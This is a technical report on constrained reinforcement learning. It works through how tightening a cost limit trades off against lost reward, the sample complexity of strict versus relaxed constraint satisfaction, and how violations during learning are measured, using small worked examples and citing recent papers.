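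Let π* be the optimal policy, with reward R* and a cost of at most τ. Let π⁰ be any policy whose cost c⁰ is strictly below τ, and call its reward R⁰. Suppose for now that the model is known and the limit is lowered by Δ. The policy π* may now break the lowered limit, but a mixture of π* and π⁰ can meet it. Toss a coin before the run and follow π⁰ with probability

w = Δ / (τ − c⁰),

and π* otherwise. The expected cost of the mixture is at most

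(1 − w)·τ + w·c⁰ = τ − w·(τ − c⁰) = τ − Δ,

so the mixture is allowed. Its expected reward is R* − w·(R* − R⁰). The tightened program returns the best policy within the lowered limit, which earns at least as much as this mixture. Therefore

reward lost ≤ Δ·(R* − R⁰) / (τ − c⁰) ≤ Δ·H / (τ − c⁰).

The last step holds when each of the H rewards lies between 0 and 1. The argument also holds only if w is at most 1, so the margin can't exceed τ − c⁰.

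Suppose that over 20 steps the cost limit is 5, the optimal policy earns 15, and a safe policy with a cost of 4 earns 12. A margin of 0.1 gives the safe policy a weight of 0.1, so the loss is at most 0.3, or 2 per cent of the optimal reward. The cruder bound with H gives 2, because it allows for a safe policy that earns nothing and an optimal one that earns 20.

The mixture is used only in the proof, so the learner doesn't have to know π⁰ to solve the tightened program. The bound therefore holds for every safe policy that can serve as π⁰, and the safest one doesn't always give the smallest bound.

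Liu and colleagues use this argument for an algorithm that applies a different margin in each episode. They bound the reward lost in each episode by ΔH/(τ − c⁰) and sum these bounds. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) applies the argument to long-run averages by mixing the two occupancy measures directly. Its bound is Δ/(τ − c⁰), without the factor H, because an average reward per step can't exceed 1. Dividing the reward, margin and slack of the finite-horizon problem by H gives the same bound, so the two results differ only in units.

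### The same argument with an estimated model

A learner solves the tightened program with estimated costs and rewards. On the good event, let e be the largest error in any policy's expected cost and eᵣ the largest error in any policy's expected reward. The estimated cost of π* may be as high as τ + e, and that of π⁰ as high as c⁰ + e. The estimated cost of the mixture is then at most τ − w·(τ − c⁰) + e, so the mixture meets the lowered limit if

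w = (Δ + e) / (τ − c⁰).

The safe policy needs more weight than before because the mixture must offset the estimation error as well as the margin. The weight is at most 1 exactly when Δ + e is at most τ − c⁰. If π⁰ is the safest policy, this is the condition from the previous section for the tightened program to have a solution.

The policy that the program returns has an estimated reward at least as high as the mixture's. Its true reward may be eᵣ lower than estimated, and the mixture's estimated reward may be eᵣ lower than its true one. In total,

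reward lost ≤ (Δ + e)·(R* − R⁰) / (τ − c⁰) + 2eᵣ.

With the smallest margin that guarantees safety, Δ = e, the first term is twice the reward that the same margin would lose in a known model. A solver that stops within some distance of the optimum adds that distance to the loss.

In the two-route example, the rewards are known and e is 0.043. The bound for a margin of 0.043 is 0.086 × 0.25 / 0.2, or 0.108. The actual loss is smaller because the bound includes the full error for every policy, whereas the slow route's cost is known exactly. Even if the estimated hazard rate is 0.443, the highest the good event allows, the program's policy takes the fast route with probability 0.157/0.443 = 0.354 and earns 0.677, a loss of 0.073.

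The argument changes slightly when the learner inflates costs instead of lowering the limit. In OptPess-LP, the algorithm that begins with a known safe policy, Liu and colleagues wait until the pessimistic cost of that policy has fallen below the midpoint between c⁰ and τ. Let g be the amount by which the pessimistic cost of π* exceeds its true cost. A mixture can then meet the limit while giving π* a weight of at least

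(τ − c⁰) / (τ − c⁰ + 2g).

If the slack of the safe policy is 0.2 and g is 0.05, this weight is two thirds, and it approaches 1 as g shrinks. The analysis of the algorithm also requires the optimistic reward of the chosen policy to be at least R*, even when the pessimistic costs exclude π*. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply the bonus in the optimistic reward by 1 + 4H/(τ − c⁰). For a horizon of 20 and a slack of 1, this factor is 81. A larger bonus makes the learner try actions with uncertain rewards more often, which also reduces the reward it earns.

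### The reward-limit curve and the shadow price

The mixing argument gives an upper bound on the loss. Let R*(t) be the highest expected reward available when the limit is t. In a known model, a margin of Δ lowers the limit from τ to τ − Δ, so the exact loss is R*(τ) − R*(τ − Δ).

Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis. Mixing two policies produces any point on the line between them, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the points fill a polygon whose corners are deterministic policies. The curve R*(t) starts at the cost of the safest policy, follows the upper edge of this polygon until it reaches the highest reward any policy can achieve, and is flat from there.

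The curve is therefore piecewise linear and concave. Its slope, the shadow price λ*, stays the same or rises as the limit falls, so each further unit of margin reduces the reward by at least as much as the last. At a corner of the curve, the slope changes and the dual variable can take any value between the two slopes. The steeper slope, on the left, applies to tightening because tightening lowers the limit.

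Concavity also gives a lower bound on the loss. At the price λ*, no policy has a Lagrangian score above R*. A policy that meets the lowered limit leaves at least Δ of the original limit unused and is credited with at least λ*Δ for it, so its reward is at most R* − λ*Δ. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, include this inequality in their analysis. Together with the mixing argument, it gives

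λ*·Δ ≤ reward lost ≤ Δ·(R* − R⁰) / (τ − c⁰).

The two sides are equal when the curve is a straight line between π⁰ and π*, as in the two-route example, where R*(t) = 0.5 + 1.25t for limits t between 0 and 0.4. The slope is 1.25, so a margin of 0.043 lowers the reward by 0.054. The mixing argument gives the same loss, since the slow route has a weight of 0.043/0.2 = 0.215 and the reward difference is 0.25. The bound with H gives 0.43, eight times the actual loss.

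Vaswani and colleagues use the price to bound the loss in an estimated model. They study discounted CMDPs and a learner that can use a simulator to sample the next state after any state and action. The true optimal policy may violate the tightened limit, but if the cost error is at most Δ, its estimated cost is within a limit raised by Δ. The tightened and raised limits are 2Δ apart, so by concavity the best rewards in the two estimated programs differ by at most 2Δλ̂, where λ̂ is the price in the tightened program. This matches the mixing argument, in which the safe policy had to offset Δ + e.

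Vaswani and colleagues must also bound λ̂, since it depends on the data. They require the margin and the error in the safest policy's cost to total at most half the slack ζ. At least half the slack then remains in the estimated program, so λ̂ is at most about 2/(ζ(1 − γ)), where 1/(1 − γ) replaces H as the largest possible total reward. To lose no more than ε overall, they set the margin at εζ(1 − γ)/40, which limits the loss from the tighter limit to about ε/10. With a discount factor of 0.99, a slack of 10 and an ε of 1, the margin is 0.0025, while total costs can be as high as 100.

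### A sharp case

The loss can be much larger when the safe and unsafe policies have similar costs. In a variant of the two-route example, the slow route costs 0.19 and the fast route 0.21, while the limit stays at 0.20 and the rewards at 0.5 and 1. The best policy again takes each route half the time and earns 0.75. But switching from the fast route to the slow one now lowers the cost by only 0.02 and still loses 0.5 in reward, so the reward lost per unit of safety margin is 0.5/0.02 = 25, twenty times as much as before.

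The table gives the best expected reward for several margins when the model is known.

| Margin | Original example (costs 0 and 0.40) | Sharp example (costs 0.19 and 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.005 | 0.744 | 0.625 |
| 0.010 | 0.738 | 0.500 |
| 0.043 | 0.696 | no feasible policy |
| 0.200 | 0.500 | no feasible policy |

A margin of 0.005 lowers the optimal reward by 0.125, or one sixth. A margin of 0.01 leaves only the slow route, and any larger margin leaves no feasible policy.

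Estimation error makes the sharp case worse. Suppose the learner knows both costs to within 0.005 and uses a margin of 0.005. The margin and the error add up to the whole slack of 0.01, so the safe policy's weight in the mixing argument is 1. The bound then allows the learner to lose the full 0.25, which is the entire benefit of the fast route. The learner does lose this much if it estimates the slow route's cost at 0.195, because the slow route is then the only policy within the lowered limit of 0.195.

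Vaswani and colleagues describe the same effect for discounted problems, where a small cost error ε′ can make the optimal policy look infeasible and reduce the reward by ε′/((1 − γ)ζ). This is the intuition behind their lower bound on the number of samples.

### When the margin exceeds the slack

Early in learning, when errors are large, the margin often exceeds the slack and the tightened program has no solution. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2021) studies a simpler problem in which decisions don't affect later states. With one constraint, its algorithm uses a margin of √(6/t) in round t. If the slack is 0.1, this margin is too large for the first 600 rounds.

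The algorithm can run during those rounds because it maximises a Lagrangian score, which always has a maximum, instead of solving the tightened program directly. It raises the multiplier λ whenever the observed cost plus the margin exceeds the limit. The primal-dual algorithm of Liu and colleagues for CMDPs works similarly. With 50 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and δ = 0.05, their formula gives a margin of about 6.3 million in the first episode, although no episode can cost more than 20.

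When no policy meets the lowered limit, the multiplier λ cannot settle at a finite value. In the sharp example with known costs and a limit lowered to 0.18, both routes have costs above that limit, so λ rises after every update. Once λ passes 25, the slow route has the higher score, and the learner always takes it. This policy is within the real limit of 0.20, but the learner loses 0.25 reward per run until the margin becomes smaller.

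### When tightening is free

A margin doesn't reduce the reward if the best policy already meets the tightened limit. In the original two-route example, the fast route has a cost of 0.4. If the limit were 0.45, the learner could always take the fast route, and a margin of up to 0.05 wouldn't reduce the reward. A larger margin would reduce it by 1.25 times the amount above 0.05.

The mixing bound doesn't reflect this because it is calculated as if π* used up the whole limit. For a limit of 0.45 and a margin of 0.05, it gives 0.05 × 0.5 / 0.45, or 0.056, although the true loss is zero. With an estimated model, π* is sure to pass the tightened test if its true cost is at least Δ + e below the limit. In that case, only the 2eᵣ from reward errors remains. A learner usually can't check this condition in advance, because doing so requires the cost of π*.

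### Small slack and high prices

Since the reward lost per unit of margin is at most H/ζ, it can be high only if the slack is small, but a small slack does not always make it high. If the slow route in the sharp example earned 0.99 instead of 0.5, the slack would still be 0.01, but moving from the fast route to the slow one would lose only 0.01 in reward. The loss per unit of margin would be 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, while the bound H/ζ would be 200.

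The price can also be moderate when the safest policy is very poor. Suppose there are three routes and the limit is 0.20:

| Route | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.190 | 0 |
| Slow | 0.192 | 0.9 |
| Fast | 0.212 | 1 |

The best policy takes the fast route with probability 0.4 and the slow route otherwise, and earns 0.94. The detour is the safest policy, with a slack of 0.01 below the limit. With the detour as π⁰, the mixing bound limits the reward lost per unit of margin to 0.94/0.01 = 94. The slow route has less slack, 0.008, but using it as π⁰ gives a bound of 0.04/0.008 = 5, which is the true rate of loss. A margin of 0.005 reduces the reward by 0.025, whereas the bound based on the detour allows a loss of 0.47.

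The reward lost per unit of margin stays this low only up to a margin of 0.008, where the best policy always takes the slow route. Beyond that, the learner has to use the detour, and the loss jumps to 0.9/0.002 = 450 per unit of margin. The expected reward is 0.9 at a margin of 0.008 and 0.45 at 0.009.

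## How much data does exact constraint satisfaction need?

The error bound e shrinks as the learner collects more data. How small it has to be depends on whether the returned policy may exceed the limit by ε (relaxed feasibility) or not at all (strict feasibility). In both cases the policy may lose at most ε in reward.

The sharpest results assume that the learner can query a simulator, also called a generative model, without limit. Sampling from a simulator exposes nobody to the hazard, so only the learner's final policy has to be safe.

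### Sample counts for the two routes

Suppose again that the learner knows everything except the hazard probability of the fast route. It accepts a reward loss of at most 0.01, and δ is 0.05. Solving Hoeffding's inequality for n gives the number of samples that keep the estimate within β of the truth:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2β²).

Halving β therefore takes four times as many samples.

If the policy may exceed the limit of 0.2 by up to 0.01, the learner can raise the limit in its program to 0.2 + β. On the good event, the optimal policy satisfies the raised limit, so the program returns a policy that earns at least the optimal reward. That policy's true cost is at most 0.2 + 2β, because the program allows an estimated cost of 0.2 + β and the estimate may be β too low. Setting β = 0.005 keeps the excess to at most 0.01 and requires about 74,000 samples.

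If no excess is allowed, the learner lowers the limit by β instead. In this example, the total loss from the margin and the estimation error is then at most 2β times the shadow price. At a shadow price of 1.25, keeping the loss within 0.01 requires β = 0.004. In the sharp example, where the routes cost 0.19 and 0.21 and the shadow price is 25, it requires β = 0.0002. The table assumes the learner already knows the slow route's cost in both cases.

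| Requirement | Shadow price | Error bound β | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of at most 0.01 | any | 0.005 | 74,000 |
| No excess | 1.25 | 0.004 | 115,000 |
| No excess | 25 | 0.0002 | 46 million |

A price 20 times as high thus requires 400 times as many samples. Adding β to the fast route's cost instead of lowering the limit reduces the last two counts to about 27,000 and 11 million, but the second is still about 400 times the first.

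The price also determines how much more data the strict requirement needs than the relaxed one. With a price of 1.25 and β = 0.004, a learner using the raised limit could guarantee an excess of at most 0.008, so exact safety takes little more data than an allowance of 0.01. At a price of 25, exact safety takes as much data as an allowance of 0.0004. An allowance of 0.01 means very little in the sharp example, because the fast route exceeds the limit by exactly 0.01 and a learner with that allowance could always take it.

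### Estimating the model once and solving it many times

Vaswani and colleagues prove the general result for discounted CMDPs with one constraint. Their learner draws N next states for each of the S·A state-action pairs and uses the observed frequencies as estimated transition probabilities. They assume the rewards and costs are known, since learning them too would not change the leading terms. In the estimated CMDP, they replace the limit τ with τ + 3ε/8 for relaxed feasibility and with τ − Δ for strict feasibility.

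A linear-program solver could take over at this point. Vaswani and colleagues use a primal-dual method instead, which adjusts a policy and a price λ in turn. It starts at λ = 0 and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc in the estimated model. This gives a deterministic policy.
2. Raise λ in proportion to the amount by which the policy's estimated cost exceeds the limit, or lower it in the same way if the cost is below the limit.
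3. Keep λ between 0 and a bound U that is larger than the optimal price, and round it to the nearest point on a fixed grid.

After T rounds the method returns an equal mixture of the T policies.

In the two-route example with the true hazard rate, the first step chooses the fast route whenever λ is below 1.25 and the slow route whenever it is above. The fast route exceeds the limit by 0.2 and the slow route falls below it by 0.2, so upward and downward moves of λ have the same size. λ hovers around 1.25, and the first step chooses the fast route in about half the rounds, which is the optimal mixture. If the limit is 0.157, upward moves are proportional to 0.243 and downward moves to 0.157, so the share of fast rounds falls to 0.157/0.4, or 0.39.

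All rounds use the same samples, so increasing the number of rounds, T, takes more computing time but no more data. With a discount factor of 0.99, an ε of 1 and a slack of 10, T is of the order of 100 million in both settings, even before constants. A linear-program solver would solve only a single program, but the slower method is preferred for a statistical reason.

### Why the method adds noise to the rewards

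A direct analysis bounds the error in every next-state probability. After N samples from one state-action pair, the errors in its S probabilities add up to about √(S/N). Keeping this total error fixed as S grows requires N proportional to S, and therefore a total number of samples proportional to S²A. This is wasteful, because a policy's cost depends on those S probabilities only through their weighted average of the next state's future cost. If the future costs are fixed in advance, the error in that average is about 1/√N times their spread, however many states there are.

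But the future costs depend on the policy, which the learner chose using the same samples. Vaswani and colleagues handle this dependence one state-action pair at a time, using a technique from earlier work on unconstrained problems. For each pair (s,a), they consider a modified model in which action a always returns the process to s and yields a fixed amount u. This model doesn't use the samples from (s,a), so for any fixed u its optimal policy doesn't depend on them. For one particular value of u, that policy is also optimal in the original estimated model.

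The right value of u depends on the samples, so the proof uses a fine grid of values. Each value gives one candidate policy, and the list of candidates is independent of the samples from (s,a). A union bound over the list adds only a logarithm to the sample count, provided the learner's policy is on the list. It is on the list if a small change in u leaves the best policy unchanged. This condition can fail when two actions are almost equally good.

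To break such ties, the method adds an independent random number between 0 and ω to each reward before solving anything. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best action in every state then beats the second best by at least ωδ(1 − γ)/(3SA²). This gap is tiny, but the sample count depends on it only logarithmically. The noise changes any policy's total reward by at most ω/(1 − γ), and the method sets ω so that this bound is ε/8 for relaxed feasibility.

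In a CMDP, noise alone cannot prevent ties between actions. When the optimal policy randomises, the two actions it uses are equally good at the optimal Lagrange multiplier λ, whatever the rewards are. Restricting λ to a fixed, finite grid chosen independently of the noise avoids this problem, because with high probability no value on the grid produces a near-tie. The randomisation then comes from mixing the policies of different rounds.

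This proof doesn't cover a linear-program solver, which goes directly to the tie. For an arbitrary CMDP solver, Vaswani and colleagues mention only a bound proportional to S²A, for relaxed feasibility. With 50 states, that is 50 times as many samples as their own method needs. They leave open whether a better proof could remove the extra factor of S.

### From the margin to the number of samples

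With N samples per pair, the estimated costs and rewards of all the policies that matter are within about

e = 1 / √( N·(1 − γ)³ )

of their true values, leaving out constants and logarithms. For relaxed feasibility, the raised limit uses up 3ε/8 of the allowed excess, the estimation error another 3ε/8, and the error of the primal-dual solver the remaining ε/4. The estimation error therefore only has to be of order ε, and the total number of samples is about

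SA / ( (1 − γ)³ε² ).

An ordinary Markov decision process needs the same number of samples. It is a special case of a CMDP, with a limit that no policy can exceed, so no method for CMDPs in general can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

The slack ζ doesn't appear in the formula. Raising the limit keeps the optimal policy feasible, so the learner doesn't give up reward for a safety margin. It also creates slack of order ε in the estimated program, which is enough to bound the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. The method therefore works even if no policy stays strictly below the true limit.

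For strict feasibility, the margin has to be of order ε(1 − γ)ζ, because the price can be as high as about 2/(ζ(1 − γ)). The proof uses the constant 1/40, while the theorem itself gives 1/20, which also works because it limits the loss from tightening to about ε/5. The estimation error has to fit inside this margin. Replacing ε by ε(1 − γ)ζ in the relaxed count gives

SA / ( (1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ² ).

The strict sample count is 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² times the relaxed one. Total cost is at most 1/(1 − γ), so (1 − γ)ζ is the slack as a fraction of the largest possible cost. The factor is 100 if the slack is a tenth of that maximum and 10,000 if it is a hundredth. With 50 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and an ε of 1, which is 1 per cent of the largest possible total reward, the relaxed formula gives 200 million samples. The strict formula gives 20 billion for a slack of 10 and 2 trillion for a slack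 of 1.

The formulas are useful for comparing problems but not for choosing a sample size, because they omit constants and logarithms. With δ = 0.05, those in the relaxed proof multiply the 200 million by more than 300,000.

They also describe the worst case for a given slack. The amount of data needed grows with the square of the price, and the slack gives only an upper bound on the price. In the variant of the sharp example where the slow route earns 0.99, the price is 0.5 but the bound from the slack is 200. A learner that relied on this bound would use a margin 400 times smaller than necessary and collect 160,000 times as many samples as it needs.

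The method takes the slack as an input, but the learner can estimate it. Vaswani and colleagues do this by repeatedly learning the safest policy, starting with an error tolerance of 1/(1 − γ) and halving it each time until the estimated slack is at least nine times the tolerance. This estimates the slack to within 20 per cent using about 1/((1 − γ)³ζ²) samples per pair. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an ε of 1, that is one ten-thousandth of the number the strict program then needs.

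### The matching lower bound

Vaswani and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can achieve strict feasibility with substantially fewer samples. They construct S·A + 1 CMDPs that are almost identical. A tree of choices leads from the start to one of S + 1 branches. In each branch, the policy can enter a rewarding state, where it collects reward for as long as it stays, or a safe state that gives no reward. The only unknowns are the probabilities of staying in the rewarding states. In the first CMDP, one branch has a slightly higher staying probability than the others. In each of the remaining S·A CMDPs, one action in another branch has a slightly higher one still.

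Let ε′ = ε(1 − γ)ζ. Choosing the better action raises the total reward collected in a rewarding state by only about ε′. This is much less than ε, so a learner without constraints could ignore the gain. But the better action also lowers the total cost by about ε′, which allows the policy to enter the rewarding state more often. This raises the optimal reward by about ε′/((1 − γ)ζ) = ε. A learner that must be safe and nearly optimal therefore has to find out whether and where such an action exists.

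Detecting the difference takes about ln(1/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε′²) samples for each candidate, and there are S·A candidates. Substituting the definition of ε′ gives the strict rate above, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem requires a discount factor close to 1 and sufficiently small ε and δ. It doesn't apply to relaxed feasibility, because a learner that may exceed the limit by ε can ignore a cost difference of ε′.

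The sharp example has the same structure on a small scale. If the learner overestimates the slow route's cost by 0.0002 and knows everything else, its program produces a policy that takes the fast route with probability 0.495 instead of 0.5 and loses 0.0025 in reward.

### Results for other kinds of CMDP

Later papers extend both rates to other settings. In the table, B and W measure how slowly an average-reward process settles, m is the number of constraints, and d is the number of features describing a state-action pair. The last row counts whole episodes, while the other rows count single samples.

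| Setting | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility | Matching lower bound for strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, simulator | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | Yes |
| Average reward, simulator | SA(B+W)/ε² | SA(B+W)/(ε²ζ²) | Only if the learner samples all pairs equally |
| m constraints, discounted, simulator | m·SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | m³·SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | None |
| d features, discounted, simulator | d²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ²) | None |
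| Episodes of H steps, no simulator | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | Carried over from the discounted case |

With a single constraint, the number of samples needed for strict satisfaction is always the number needed for relaxed satisfaction multiplied by (largest possible reward / slack)². The largest possible reward is 1/(1 − γ) in a discounted problem, 1 when reward is averaged per step, and H in an episode of H steps.

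For average rewards, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* measures difficulty by two quantities. The transient time B bounds the expected number of steps before the process enters its recurring states. The bias span W bounds how much the starting state can change the total reward or cost, after subtracting the long-run average. (The paper calls this span H, but this report uses H for the horizon.) The learner must know bounds on B and W that hold for every deterministic policy, as well as a lower bound on the slack. The proof also assumes that random fluctuations in the discounted totals stay below a level set by B + W. This assumption keeps the number of samples down, because the method's discount factor is extremely close to 1 (about 0.999992 when B + W = 10 and ε = ζ = 0.1).

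The lower bound for this setting has two parts. The part for W holds for every learner, including adaptive ones, which use what they have seen to decide where to sample next. The part for B holds only for learners that draw the same number of samples from every state-action pair. An adaptive learner might therefore need less data than the table suggests in processes that settle slowly.

Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extend the method of Vaswani and colleagues to m constraints. Each constraint has its own Lagrange multiplier, so the number of grid points grows exponentially with m. The union bound takes the logarithm of this number, which adds a factor of m to the sample count. The slack is now the largest distance any policy can keep from its nearest limit, and the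 learner needs a positive lower bound on it. The sample count grows by a factor of m for relaxed feasibility and m³ for strict feasibility, so three constraints multiply the counts by 3 and 27. Buckley and colleagues trace the additional m² to the same grid and suspect that it is unnecessary. An earlier algorithm by Bai and colleagues has only a factor of m for strict feasibility, although its count contains one more factor of 1/(1 − γ).

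A table of transition probabilities is of little use when there are millions of states and most of them never occur in the data. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) assumes instead that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear functions of d known features. The learner samples only about d well-chosen state-action pairs and uses least squares to extend the results to all the others, so the number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of states.

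Their proof separates the CMDP from the method that solves it. Suppose one routine solves ordinary Markov decision processes, another evaluates the cost of a given policy, and each has an error of at most f for rewards between 0 and 1. Raising the limit by 2f gives a policy that loses at most 4f in reward and exceeds the limit by at most 6f. Lowering it by 4f gives a safe policy that loses at most 16f/(ζ(1 − γ)) in reward, if f is at most ζ/6. The second routine is necessary because the first routine's error bound covers only the combined score r − λc, in which errors in the reward and the cost can cancel.

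In the linear setting, the sample count for relaxed feasibility is higher than the known lower bound for unconstrained problems by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. For strict feasibility, Liu, Yang and Vaswani conjecture a lower bound of d²/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²), which is lower than their own result by the same factor.

A learner without a simulator has to reach a state before it can try an action there. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies this case for episodes of H steps. Its algorithm uses optimistic rewards and subtracts a bonus from the costs, so it underestimates the cost of policies it knows little about. Over K episodes, the average underestimate is about √(SAH³/K). For strict feasibility, the algorithm lowers the limit by ζε/(2H). Once K is large enough that the average underestimate is no larger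 than this margin, the average true cost of the K policies is within the limit. Solving for K gives the strict count in the table. With 50 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = ζ = 1, the formulas give 1.6 million episodes for relaxed feasibility and 640 million for strict feasibility.

The algorithm returns an equal mixture of the K policies. This mixture is safe because its cost is the average of their costs, but many of the episodes may have exceeded the limit. Keeping every episode safe is a harder requirement. The algorithm also needs to know the slack in advance.

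To avoid an extra factor of S, Liu, Li and Yang update the estimated model only when visits to some state-action pair at some step have doubled, using only data collected since the previous update. This keeps the number of possible update histories small enough for a union bound. Their sample count for relaxed feasibility matches the known lower bound for learning without constraints. For strict feasibility, they point out that a simulator can generate whole episodes, so learning from episodes can't be easier than learning from a simulator. They then convert the discounted lower bound by replacing 1/(1 − γ) with H, without a separate proof. The conversion is plausible because an episode contains H samples, which lowers the count by a factor of H, but the transition probabilities may differ at each of the H steps, which raises it by the same factor.

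### Existing data and easier problems

Sometimes the learner can't collect data and has only records of what someone else did. As Liu, Yang and Vaswani note, guarantees for such offline data depend on how well the records cover the relevant states and actions. If past drivers took the fast route in 1 per cent of their runs, the 115,000 samples from the first table require about 11.5 million recorded runs. If they never took it, no number of records is enough. In *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022), Chen, Zhang and Wen measure coverage by dividing how often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair by how often that pair appears in the data, and taking the largest ratio over all pairs. They prove that the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to this ratio.

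All the rates so far grow with 1/ε², so a loss ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, obtain a rate close to 1/ε for any fixed CMDP. A limited amount of data is enough to identify the optimal corner of the linear program if it is clearly better than the others. Their algorithm then solves the program again in each period with the remaining cost budget, so later decisions correct earlier overspending or underspending. The constant in the rate depends on how much better the best corner is than the others, and it can be very large when two corners are nearly equal. This result is compatible with the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, which uses different CMDPs for each ε, with differences that shrink as ε does.

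## How can a learner stay within the limit in every episode?

A learner without a simulator collects its data in real episodes, so every policy it tries has a real expected cost. Strict feasibility applies only to the policy it returns at the end. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* that a robot may collide with things during training even if its final policy is safe.

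Let πₖ be the policy that the learner follows in episode k, for k = 1, …, K. The learner's regret is the total expected reward it loses compared with following the best safe policy in every episode:

regret = Σₖ ( R* − R(πₖ) ).

If the regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode tends to zero. A learner could keep its regret low by ignoring the cost limit, so an analysis must also bound the violations.

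### Soft violation, hard violation and no violation

Researchers measure violations during learning in two ways:

soft violation = max{ 0, Σₖ ( C(πₖ) − τ ) }

hard violation = Σₖ max{ 0, C(πₖ) − τ }

Soft violation adds up all the differences from the limit, so an episode below the limit can cancel one above it. Hard violation adds up only the excesses. The strictest requirement is no violation, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, C(πₖ) ≤ τ in every episode.

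Suppose the learner's policy in the two-route example is to take the fast route in episode 1 and the slow route in episode 2. The expected costs are 0.4 and 0, and the limit is 0.2. The differences from the limit are +0.2 and −0.2, so the soft violation is zero and the hard violation is 0.2. The regret is also zero, because the rewards of 1 and 0.5 add up to twice the optimum of 0.75. If the learner alternates like this for 1,000 episodes, its regret and soft violation are still zero, but 500 episodes have twice the allowed expected cost and the hard violation is 100.

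A learner that tosses a coin before each episode takes the fast route as often as the alternating learner, but it never violates the limit because its policy in every episode is the coin toss, which has an expected cost of 0.2. Under the alternating learner, a traveller in an odd-numbered episode faces a hazard probability of 0.4, and the next traveller's safety doesn't lower it.

Primal-dual methods are prone to this kind of alternation because their policy switches whenever the multiplier λ crosses the value at which two policies have equal scores. Yu and colleagues cite experiments in which learners oscillated between safe and unsafe policies. Efroni and colleagues prove bounds only on soft violation for their Lagrangian algorithms. They believe this limitation comes from the known convergence guarantees for this type of optimisation rather than from their analysis. Liu, Li and Yang also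 measure soft violation during learning.

Soft violation suits a limit on a total, such as the energy a radio uses in a month, but not a limit in a setting where each episode affects a different person. A small hard violation is a stronger guarantee, but it still allows many unsafe episodes. If the policy in each episode k exceeds the limit by 0.1/√k, all of the first 10,000 policies are unsafe, yet their hard violation is only about 20, or 0.002 per episode.

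Even a nearly constant hard violation allows some unsafe episodes, and achieving it can mean a much larger regret bound. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) keeps hard violation constant up to logarithmic factors, with a margin that shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/6), where t is the episode number. Its regret bound grows like T^(5/6) over T episodes. For a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, while √T is 1,000.

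The count should also include every policy the learner runs. Zhou and colleagues study a learner that adds random exploratory actions to its chosen policies. They prove a bound of order √K on the hard violation of the chosen policies alone. With the exploratory actions included, their best bound is of order K^(7/8), which is about 178 times as large for a million episodes.

### Why the learner needs a safe policy at the start

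A learner that knows nothing about the process cannot guarantee that its first episode will be safe. Suppose there are two routes. One has no cost and the other leads to the hazard with probability 0.6, but the learner doesn't know which. Whatever its first policy is, the learner takes one of the routes with probability at least 0.5. If that is the hazardous route, the expected cost is at least 0.3, above the limit of 0.2.

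Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the learner starts with a safe baseline policy π⁰ and knows its expected cost c⁰, which is strictly below τ. The baseline can have a very low reward. It could be an existing controller that engineers trust but want to improve.

The inequality has to be strict because the learner needs the slack τ − c⁰ to experiment. If the baseline used up the whole limit, replacing it with an unknown policy in even 1 per cent of runs could push the expected cost over τ. With some slack, the learner can use almost any policy in a small share of runs and keep the expected cost within τ.

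A learner that knows the baseline is safe, but not its exact cost, can run it repeatedly and average the observed costs. Liu and colleagues let it stop when the estimated slack is at least three times the estimate's error bound. The estimate plus the error bound then lies at most halfway from c⁰ to τ, so the learner can use this sum in place of c⁰ and keep at least half of the true slack. These episodes are all safe because the learner runs only the baseline.

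### Two earlier algorithms

OptCMDP, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, needs no baseline, but it doesn't keep every episode safe. Before each episode, it chooses a policy together with a plausible model in which that policy meets the limit, as the algorithm of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues does. It does this by solving a larger linear program, with a variable for every combination of state, action and next state at each step. For 50 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that is 200,000 variables instead of 4,000.

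Because the learner is optimistic about costs, it systematically exceeds the limit. The excess shrinks roughly like 1/√k as data accumulate, so the total over K episodes grows like √K. Regret and hard violation both have bounds of this order. The original bound contains a count of possible transitions. Later papers replace this count with different upper bounds, so Liu and colleagues give the full bound as H²√(S³AK), while Yu and colleagues give it as H²√(S²AK).

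*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) uses pessimistic costs instead. Its algorithm, C-UCRL, keeps every policy within the limit on long-run average cost with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner must already know the transition probabilities and learns only the rewards and costs. The paper's example is a Mars rover that knows how its movements work but not how dangerous each place is. Because the transitions are known, the predicted visits have no error, so the bonus on each estimated cost only has to cover the error in that cost.

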